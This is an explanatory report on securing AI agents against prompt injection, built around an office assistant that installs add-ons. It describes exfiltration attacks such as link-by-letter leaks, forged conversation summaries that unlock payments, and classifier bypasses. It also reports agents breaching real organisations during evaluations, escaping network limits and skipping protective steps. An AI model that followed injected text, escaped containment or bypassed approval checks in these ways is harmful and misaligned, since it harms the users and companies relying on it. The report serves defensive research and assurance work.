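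A credential is a digital key that proves the agent has permission to use a service. The company can issue a key that allows one installation and expires after ten minutes, instead of giving the assistant the employee's permanent password. The harness can add this key to the request after the policy check, so the model never receives it and can't reveal it.

Short-lived credentials are most useful against a thief who copies a key and tries it the next day. They help much less against prompt injection, because the agent acts on the injection during the task, while the key still works. Narrow permissions matter more there. If the key can install an add-on but can't open the ledger, a deceived agent can't use it to reach the ledger, however long the key lasts.

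All these controls have to work at the moment the agent acts, whatever steps led up to it. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a protective step fails, such as a scan for confidential data before an upload. In 41 of 249 runs in which they made such a step fail, the agent took the sensitive action without the required protection, though nobody had told it to skip the step. When software checked the requirements immediately before each sensitive action, they observed no such lapses in 576 scheduled runs.

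### When containment fails

Even the developers of the most capable agents have failed to contain them during tests. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The test environments had been misconfigured.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a similar failure. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot, after which the company stopped that training run.

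These incidents don't show how often a deceived office assistant would escape a sandbox, because no outsider had manipulated the agents with a web page, and the agents in the cybersecurity evaluations were working on hacking tasks. But an attacker who takes control of an agent gains whatever access a misconfigured sandbox leaves open.

A company therefore needs to test the sandbox as well as the model inside it. Before the assistant is given real files, engineers can run a simple program in the sandbox that tries to open forbidden files and contact forbidden servers. They should repeat this test after every change to the tools or network settings, since one new connection can undo the isolation. They also need to keep the activity logs outside the sandbox, where a compromised agent cannot alter them.

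## When an agent may act without a human check

Sandboxes, permission rules and narrow credentials reduce the damage a deceived office assistant can do, but the company still has to decide which of the remaining actions need a person's approval. Two well-known rules base this decision on the agent's capabilities, so the company doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is.

### The lethal trifecta

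Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

All three versions of the add-on task have this combination. As with ShadowLeak, the data can leave during the research, before anyone in version A or B makes a decision.

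The remedy is to remove at least one of the three. Willison (2026) considers the outward channel the easiest to cut without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, sets fixed limits on outbound requests. An injection can still reach the model and distort its answer, but has fewer ways to send data to the attacker.

It is hard to completely close the channel through which an agent can leak data. Willison describes Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's chat assistant. The assistant could open a web address only if the user had typed it, the search tool had returned it, or it appeared on a page the assistant had already opened. Paul built a site that asked the assistant to spell out its user's name by following a link for each letter. The links it followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since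 stopped the assistant from following links on the pages it opens.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta but also covers harmful actions other than theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
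- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, for example by installing a program or paying an invoice. An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously. It needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Suppose the company blocked every way for version C to send data out. Version C would then pass Willison's test but fail Meta's, because it could still install a malicious add-on on a computer that holds the company's books.

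Version A can satisfy Meta's rule if the harness limits its web requests. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant with private data may open only addresses from trusted sources, and none that it constructs itself. Version B needs the same limit, as well as approval of the installation.

Version C is harder to fix. Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, an agent may research the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The assistant could do its research this way, but the installation would still change a sensitive system based on what the assistant had read on the web. The rule would therefore still require approval or an equally reliable check.

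### An agent with no private data

Suppose the assistant works on a computer with no files or mailbox but may install any software. It reads a false comparison page and installs a malicious add-on as a result. The assistant has processed untrustworthy input and changed state, but it has no private data.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's original diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "Safe". Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objected in a comment in *New prompt injection papers* that untrustworthy input and the ability to change state can cause harm without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

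The wording of the rule partly answers him, because the second property covers sensitive systems as well as private data. Meta's example of an agent without this property works in a test environment, where an injection would have no meaningful impact. The assistant's computer counts as a sensitive system if it is on the company network or if someone will later use it for accounting, and the assistant then has all three properties. The rule gives the right answer here only if the company has correctly judged which systems are sensitive. A developer who looks only for private data would wrongly conclude that the assistant can act without a human check.

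Counting properties within a session also misses delayed harm. The assistant might install the add-on on Monday, on an empty computer with nothing sensitive within reach, and an employee might connect it to the company's financial records on Thursday.

Meta states that the rule does not cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's response. In version C, however, misinformation can be enough to get a malicious add-on installed.

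### What a person can check before approving

When an agent needs all three properties, Meta's main remedy is human approval. In version B, the employee sees the name of the add-on and the assistant's reasons for choosing it. They can check the price and perhaps the vendor's reputation, but they probably can't tell what the installer will do.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A separate file defines what "clean" does, so the command may delete only files that the computer can regenerate in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. Someone who reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

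People also approve requests out of habit. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to pay more attention when requests are less frequent and easier to understand.

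Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in permission prompts by paying 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

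The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the automated alternative. Even so, 13.6 percent is too low for a company to count frequent prompts as a strong safeguard.

Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point switched off Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

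### How automated approval works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of these prompts. In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Auto mode uses two checks. The first scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injections and adds a warning when it finds one. The second is a classifier, itself a language model, that decides whether each potentially harmful action may run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so text in a malicious web page can't reach it directly and a deceived agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

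The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block the action, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls, this second step reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run on Anthropic's cloud, the prompt waits until someone opens the session, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

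The table gives the share of dangerous actions that auto mode missed in Anthropic's tests and one by Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic. The tests used different versions of auto mode.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
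| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The first row covers only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history. Agents themselves have the same problem judging permission.

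### Independent tests of automated approval

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent. The result therefore mainly reflects the models' own resistance and shows little about how much the classifier adds. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an earlier Claude model, so an attacker who tuned them on the newer models might do better.

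Wu and colleagues tested auto mode independently and found much weaker protection. When they hid harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, 62.7 percent of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6 percent with no approval system. On a broader set of tasks, the rates were 14.8 and 19.7 percent. The researchers used another company's model as the classifier and a non-Claude agent, so these rates don't apply directly to Anthropic's product, although Anthropic's classifier also decides without running the command first.

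Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a temporary copy of the workspace with no network access. A model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, using the same agent and approving model, harm in the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent.

The report also made the approver less likely to block harmless commands. In Wu's own harness, the approver blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions of these tasks without the report and 1.0 percent with it. A malicious program could evade Caper by detecting the temporary copy and waiting to act until it runs for real. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in this way.

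Auto mode also has difficulty when permission is unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits to files inside the project bypass the classifier. These scenarios were much harder than everyday work, so the rate is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in practice.

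Auto mode's classifier does not receive web content, which is a drawback in the add-on task. It would receive the employee's request to install an accounting add-on and the command to install one, but not the false reviews that led the assistant to choose a bad add-on, so it would probably have no reason to block the installation.

### When a check is worth its cost

A company can't give every action the same scrutiny, so it needs a way to choose. Let p be the chance that an attacker has compromised the action, L the loss if so, and d the share of bad actions that the check catches. The check is worth making when

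p × L × d > cost of the check.

Suppose p is 0.1 percent and d is 0.8. A check is worth up to 4 euros on a 5,000-euro payment and up to 0.16 euros on a 200-euro payment. If a reviewer costs 40 euros an hour, that covers at most six minutes on the larger payment and 14 seconds on the smaller one.

The value of a check depends heavily on d. If the reviewer does no better than the testers in Anthropic's study, d is 0.136 and checking the 5,000-euro payment is worth only 0.68 euros, or about a minute of the reviewer's time.

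A second check is worth even less if the first already catches nearly everything the second would. In the same study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. Adding the testers to auto mode would raise the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, which would be worth about 3 cents for the 5,000-euro payment. A finance director who reviews five payments a day could do far better, but a company should measure the director's performance before relying on it.

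L is the loss the company cannot recover. If it can remove an add-on and restore its books from a backup, L is mainly the cost of the repair. A leak of the ledger can't be undone, so L may be very large even when no money leaves the company.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude classified 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled tool calls as irreversible. A person who reviewed only those would receive eight requests per 1,000 calls and might read them properly. However, Claude judged each call in isolation, which can make a risky call look harmless. Changing a supplier's saved bank account is reversible, for example, but the next payment to that account may not be.

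Designers can also misjudge which actions are harmless. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison describes how an agent hijacked by prompt injection could exploit this by sending the user a message containing an external image. As in EchoLeak, displaying the image leaked data, which here could include links to the user's files.

### Why p is unreliable

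The company might estimate p from its past payments, but an attacker can change p. If the company checks only payments above 1,000 euros, the attacker can send invoices for 900.

If p, the chance of losing a payment, is 0.1 percent, the expected loss on 100 unchecked payments of 200 euros is 20 euros. If an attacker is behind all 100 payments and they all succeed, the loss is 20,000 euros. Willison similarly calls 99 percent a failing grade for a filter, because an attacker will look for the 1 percent it misses.

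The attacker can also influence d by hiding the harm in a script that the reviewer is unlikely to open, or by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests first.

The company can reduce its dependence on p by assuming that an attack will succeed and limiting the total loss. With a limit of 1,000 euros a day on unchecked payments, an attack can cost at most 1,000 euros for each day it goes unnoticed. The limit has to cover all the assistant's payments together, or the attacker can divide the money among several suppliers.

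Random checks help because the attacker can't know which payments will be checked. If a person checks one payment in 20 and catches 80 percent of the forgeries they see, each forged payment has a 4 percent chance of being caught. On average, 24 forgeries would succeed before one was caught. At 200 euros each, they would cost the company 4,800 euros.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that risks to people grow as they give an agent more control, and favours systems that keep some human control.

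The case for requiring a human check is strongest where a mistake would be severe and nobody foresaw the situation. Fixed rules cover only the actions their designer thought of, and an automated approver may misunderstand a new situation in the same way the agent does. A person can stop to ask why the agent is attempting the action at all.

Willison (2026) describes an August 2026 incident in which auto mode allowed an agent to start a malicious program. Claude then detected the problem, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped the program. Willison agrees with the researcher who reported the incident that unattended agents need a sandbox and restricted network access if an attacker might target them.

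The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment weakens any claim that an agent is safe simply because a person clicks "approve". It doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because a person can control an agent without approving every command. A person can set the agent's limits, approve its plan or decide on the few irreversible actions.

### The case for gradual adoption

Government guidance on gradual adoption takes a middle position. A company that starts with version A can find out how often the assistant chooses badly before letting it install anything. The company can then move to version B, and later let the assistant install low-risk add-ons on its own. This way, the company finds problems while they are still easy to fix and learns which permissions the assistant needs.

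Individual users already extend trust in a similar way. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent.

Months without an incident are good evidence that an assistant rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but poor evidence that it can withstand attacks, because an attacker may show no interest in it until it can spend money. Each increase in autonomy therefore needs new security tests, even if the assistant's record is perfect.

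### The case for bounded autonomy

Developers argue that an agent working within firm limits can be safer than one that constantly asks for permission. People who are prompted too often learn to click without reading and are tempted to switch the checks off. Automated checks aren't subject to fatigue, and in Anthropic's study, auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

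Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

On this view, people should watch for problems and step in when necessary. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, so the experienced users had not stopped paying attention. But stepping in works only while there is time to prevent or undo the harm, and an email containing the ledger is sent within a second.

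OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a related case for limiting agents' authority. A valid credential may give an agent access to a system, but it doesn't establish which actions the agent may take there. Security teams therefore have to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

### Where the conditions agree and differ

Anthropic and Meta agree more about high-stakes actions than it appears from their conclusions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and Meta requires supervision when an agent combines all three properties. Both developers would also restrict an agent's access before relying on a person to approve its actions.

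They disagree mainly about what counts as independent verification. Anthropic lets a second model replace the person for most actions. Meta accepts reliable validation by something other than a person, but in 2025 it still preferred conventional software limits and human approval. It described oversight by other agents as a subject for research. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. He prefers to keep dangerous tools and data away from the agent.

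A second model is only a partly independent check if it shares the agent's weaknesses or relies on the same false information. A list of approved add-ons is more independent, because a web page can't change it. A trial installation also provides new evidence by showing some of what the software does.

For version C, the company could let the assistant install an add-on without a human check if the add-on is on the company's approved list, the first installation runs in a sandbox with made-up accounts, and the company can remove the software afterwards. The assistant's credential should allow the installation but not access to the ledger or the mailbox. A person should still decide whether to connect the add-on to the real books, because the company can't undo a leak.

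## What evidence can support a claim that an agent is secure

Before the company lets version C of the office assistant install add-ons without a human check, it needs evidence that the approved list, the sandbox and the narrow credential will withstand an attack. Testers can attack the whole assistant, but their results cover only the attacks they tried. Engineers can prove facts about the code around the model, but a proof covers only the code it is about. Staff can also monitor the assistant at work.

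### What a clean test result shows

Suppose testers attack the assistant n times and never succeed. If each attack had a true success rate of p and the trials were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean trials, the testers can therefore claim an attack success rate below 1 percent. To claim a rate below one in 100,000, the limit in the example claim for version C, they need about 300,000 clean trials. If one attack succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

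At five minutes per task, 300,000 trials take 25,000 hours, or about ten days with 100 copies of the assistant running at once. The developer of a mass-market agent could probably afford this, but a small company would struggle.

The bound also applies only to the average over the attacks in the test. Suppose the testers wrote 300 malicious pages and ran each one 1,000 times without a success. The upper bound on the average success rate is then one in 100,000, but the bound for any single page is 0.3 percent. A page that works 0.2 percent of the time has about a 14 percent chance of failing in all 1,000 runs. An attacker who found that page and published it widely would succeed at 200 times the claimed maximum rate.

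Trials are often less independent than they look. If a model resists 300 rewordings of one trick for the same reason each time, testers learn little more than they would from a single rewording.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who makes m independent attempts, each with success rate p, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the success rate is one in 100,000, that chance is 1 percent after 1,000 attempts and 63 percent after 100,000. A limit on the success rate that looks too strict for one attempt can therefore be reasonable for an agent that strangers can attack repeatedly.

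Real attempts are not always independent. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reported tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks' average success rate was 57 percent after one attempt and 80 percent after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80 percent, presumably because some tasks were much harder for the attacker than others.

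An average success rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk. CAISI recommends reporting each of the five attack tasks separately, because they ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Downloading and running a malicious script had both a high success rate and severe consequences, which a company could not learn from the average alone.

### Attackers who invent new methods

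Both calculations assume a fixed success rate, but an attacker can raise it by finding a better attack. Trials in which every attack fails are not enough to confirm the security claim, because it covers every attack open to the attacker, and a single one that succeeds more often than the claim allows would refute it.

CAISI's tests show how large the gap between known and new attacks can be. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against the upgraded model, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three environments, which the staff had not used to develop them.

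An attacker who learns from failures also gains more from repetition than the formula predicts. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of forged permission, the initial success rate was one in 150. At that rate, 45 independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 26 percent of scenarios. The attacker in the tests revised its emails after each failure and succeeded in 96.7 percent.

Testers can still support a narrower claim by counting teams instead of attempts. Suppose 20 independent teams each spend two weeks attacking the assistant, with full knowledge of its design, and all of them fail. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed in two weeks is about 14 percent. This bound covers new methods if the teams were free to invent them. But reducing it to 1 percent would take about 300 teams, and it would not apply to a more skilled team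 or to one that had a year.

### An assurance case for version C

The company can rely less on such tests by choosing a design where the worst harms do not depend on the model's judgment. Suppose version C researches add-ons in a run that has no access to company files. It then chooses from eight that the IT department has vetted, and a separate installer checks the choice. A person still decides whether to connect the add-on to the real books.

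The table sets out an assurance case for this design. The test results are invented for illustration.

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No web page can make the assistant install unapproved software or send out the ledger. Planted pages lead it to the attacker's preferred choice among the approved add-ons in at most 10 percent of attacked tasks. | Depends on the rows below |
| Attacker | Can publish any web page, knows the design and can rehearse on the same model. Cannot email the company or enter its network. | Assumed |
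| Design guarantee: installer | The installer refuses any file whose digital fingerprint is not on the approved list. | Proved, for the installer's code |
| Design guarantee: access | The assistant's credential opens neither the ledger nor the mailbox. | Proved from the access rules, if the file server enforces them correctly |
| Tests of the sandbox | A test program tries 500 known routes to files and outside servers, and all of them fail. | Sampled |
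| Tests of the choice | In 300 attacked tasks, the assistant picks the attacker's add-on 15 times. | Sampled |
| Monitoring | A decoy ledger triggers an alarm if anything opens it, and staff test the alarm every month. | Sampled |
| Other assumptions | Nobody has tampered with the list, the vetted add-ons are harmless, and the employee's request is genuine. | Assumed |
| Remaining doubt | An unknown route out of the sandbox, or a hidden flaw in an approved add-on. | Not measured |

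The proof about the installer can be short. The installer computes a fingerprint from the file and starts an installation only if the fingerprint matches one of eight stored values. The proof doesn't depend on the model or any web page, so it holds even if an attacker completely controls the model's output. It assumes that nobody can make a second file with the same fingerprint, a standard assumption in cryptography.

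The list needs fingerprints because software can change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, someone uploaded a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, to the public Python package index, where an installer that checked only the name would have accepted it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports nearly 47,000 downloads during the three hours it was available.

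The 15 successes in 300 tests support an upper bound of about 8 percent on the rate at which similar attacks influence the choice. That rate would be far too high for leaks of the ledger, but it may be acceptable here because the company loses at most the price of a worse product from a vetted list. The bound would cover only old attacks unless the testers also included newly invented ones.

The assumptions limit the whole case. If A stands for all of them holding, then

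P(harm) ≤ P(A fails) + P(harm | A holds).

For unapproved software, the proof makes the second term zero. But if the company thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody has tampered with the list, it cannot claim that the risk is below one in 100,000, however many attacks the assistant has resisted. Rather than test the model further, the company would do better to restrict who can edit the list and have a second person confirm each change.

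### How much monitoring can show

Monitoring can show that an assumption behind a security claim is false. If the decoy ledger's alarm goes off, something has reached files that the access rules should have protected, and the company knows that its case for the agent's security has failed.

A year without incidents is much weaker evidence, because the assistant may not have met a single attack. Khodayari and colleagues found about eight injections per million web pages. At that rate, if the assistant does 1,000 tasks in the year and reads 20 pages for each, it would be expected to meet 0.16 injections across those 20,000 pages.

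Public records of incidents have a similar weakness. OWASP, the software security organisation, based a quarter of its 2026 ranking of language-model risks on 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest on a vote by practitioners, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection came first overall but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to block injections, so few clean examples reach public databases. This is plausible, but the record is also consistent with practitioners overestimating the threat, so it does not show how dangerous injection is.

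### How a summary can undo a permission check

An assurance case describes one version of a system. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how a routine feature of the harness can break a defence without changing the defence's code.

Fei and colleagues studied systems that derive an agent's permissions from the user's request, mainly Progent. These systems assume that the latest user message contains the user's own words. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long sessions the harness uses compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code and Codex insert this summary as a user message, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that they recorded in the two products.

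In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. When the session gets long, a summary of it lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats the summary as a new request and permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

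With small models from 2024 as the agent and the summariser, attacks after compaction succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it. The result depended on where the summary was placed. When the researchers supplied it as a user message, the attacker's account or address was added to the permissions in 16 of 30 tests, compared with none of 28 when they supplied the same summaries as tool results.

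The researchers had also changed Progent to derive new permissions for each request. Its own integrations derive them once per session, so a later summary cannot alter them. But with fixed permissions, agents completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with the change. A company might well make the same change to get a more useful agent, and Progent's earlier test results would then no longer apply.

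### Why a better summary is not enough

Newer models were good at spotting injected commands. When GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, they marked the attacker's account or address as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely marked it when the attacker wrote ordinary data instead of commands.

In one test, the user gave the agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and contained a different account number but no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59 percent when another did. Permissions derived from the user's messages never allowed it. In a further run, an agent working under the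 summary's permissions completed the false payment in 33 of 80 cases.

Fei and colleagues prove that a better summary cannot fully solve this. Let p(L) be the probability that the system allows a payment to the account in a legitimate record, and p(A) the probability that it allows one to the account in a forged record. If the system sees only text, with no reliable sign of who wrote each part, then

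p(L) − p(A) ≤ TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the text the system receives in the two cases. It runs from 0, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1, when the system can always tell them apart. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95 percent of legitimate records must accept at least 85 percent of forged ones. When TV is 0, it accepts both equally often, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. An injected command is easier to catch because a normal rent notice doesn't contain instructions to an AI.

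### A repair and its own assurance case

Their repair gives the permission system different input than the agent receives. When a user's message arrives, the harness attaches a numbered tag that only someone with a secret key could produce. At compaction, a trusted program copies the user's messages word for word and tags the complete list in order. Before the system derives new permissions, a gate checks every tag, the order and the number of messages. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions. The agent can still read the summary, but its permissions no longer depend on it.

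The table gives the results of 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo under each arrangement.

| Source of the permissions | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Tagged user messages | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Tagged user messages | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
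| Request, before any compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The single attack in the fourth row had also succeeded before compaction, so the gate did not introduce it.

The 40 clean sessions support only an upper bound of about 7 percent on the failure rate. The proof adds far more, because it establishes that the permission system receives either exactly the user's messages, complete and in order, or nothing. The researchers also tried eight ways of forging, replaying, reordering or omitting messages in 608 trials, and none got false text past the gate. These trials mainly check that the code matches the proof.

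The proof, too, assumes that the secret keys stay out of the agent's reach, that the harness identifies the user correctly, and that text the user pastes counts as the user's own. The gate also doesn't help when the user lets a document supply the account number, because the company then has to authenticate the document. The tests replayed benchmark sessions, and the researchers have not yet built the gate into a commercial product.

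### Which evidence to renew after a change

Small differences in a harness can affect security as much as changing the model. The harness OpenHands listed the attacker's payment as pending work in its summaries, and the new permissions named the attacker's account for 9 of the 11 summaries that kept the payment. Gemini CLI recorded the payment as blocked by Progent, and the new permissions named the attacker's account for 3 of the 20 summaries that kept it. An engineer who edits the summary prompt to make summaries more helpful could therefore weaken the agent's security without realising it.

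A change can also improve security. In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's automated reviewer so that it treats summaries as the assistant's words instead of the user's. Fei and colleagues tested both versions of the reviewer with summaries rewritten to list a payment to the attacker as the user's pending request. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments, and the later one approved none.

CaMeL was less affected, but the attacker's action still succeeded in 3 of 36 banking sessions after compaction. It succeeded in none when the researchers removed the injection from the summary. CaMeL's guarantee depends on trusting the user's request, so it gives little protection when the harness presents a summary as that request.

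For version C, the company could decide in advance which evidence each change cancels.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tests of how the assistant chooses add-ons | The proof about the installer |
| New tool or app connection | The review of access rules and the tests of the sandbox | The proof about the installer, if the tool cannot install software |
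| New memory or summary system | Tests of long sessions, and any permissions derived from the conversation | The approved list, which is outside the conversation |
| New version of an add-on | The vetting of that add-on and its fingerprint | Everything about the other add-ons |

Rerunning old attacks after each change is a quick way to find obvious damage. It cannot replace a new round of adaptive attacks, because a developer may have trained the new model on the old attacks. The company also has to know when a change happens. If it rents the model, its contract should name a fixed version or require notice before the developer replaces the model.

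### NIST's work on agent security

NIST is still developing its guidance for agents. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for examples and recommendations on securing agents, partly to help it develop ways of measuring their security (Federal Register, 2026). Newer US agency documents use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, following an executive order in September.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the project closest to a checklist for companies. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue for one kind of system. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems with several agents. The project page, as updated on 20 October 2026, listed no draft of either. The only outline available was for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts sales.

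A week later, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and recommends deterministic decisions about access, which fits the installer in the assurance case. It acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every tenet. A company that follows the tenets would have better logs and clearer permissions to show an auditor, but no measured rate of successful attacks.

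NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document also recommends independent external auditors and a risk assessment before deployment.

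However, the document's central definition leaves out most of the attacks on the office assistant. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes a significant action that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Sending out the ledger would count if the assistant did it on its own, but not if it was following an attacker's instruction on a web page, although the company could still treat that leak as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The assistant could therefore pass an audit based only on control incidents even after a successful prompt injection.

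NIST also published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft defines common terms for attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, which would help auditors compare developers' claims.

CAISI's 2025 experiments are the only part of this work with reported results from adaptive attacks. The experiments were research on how to test agents, and neither the tenets nor the incident practices require companies to repeat them.

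### OWASP and other guidance

OWASP's 2026 list of language-model risks advises designers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. This supports basing an assurance case on the installer rather than on the model's resistance to being fooled. The list covers models as components of an application, and OWASP has a separate top ten for agents with tools and memory.

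It also publishes a yearly report on agents, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. The 2025 edition described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition draws on catalogued software flaws, vendors' warnings and reports of breaches, according to Help Net Security. The 2026 edition is therefore better evidence that attacks happen outside laboratories. It doesn't show how often they fail, so a company can't use it to estimate how often attacks on its own agent would succeed.

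OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for builders and defenders, covers assurance testing as well as design, access controls and run-time protection. Following a guide is weaker evidence of security than passing a test, because two companies can apply the same advice with very different care.

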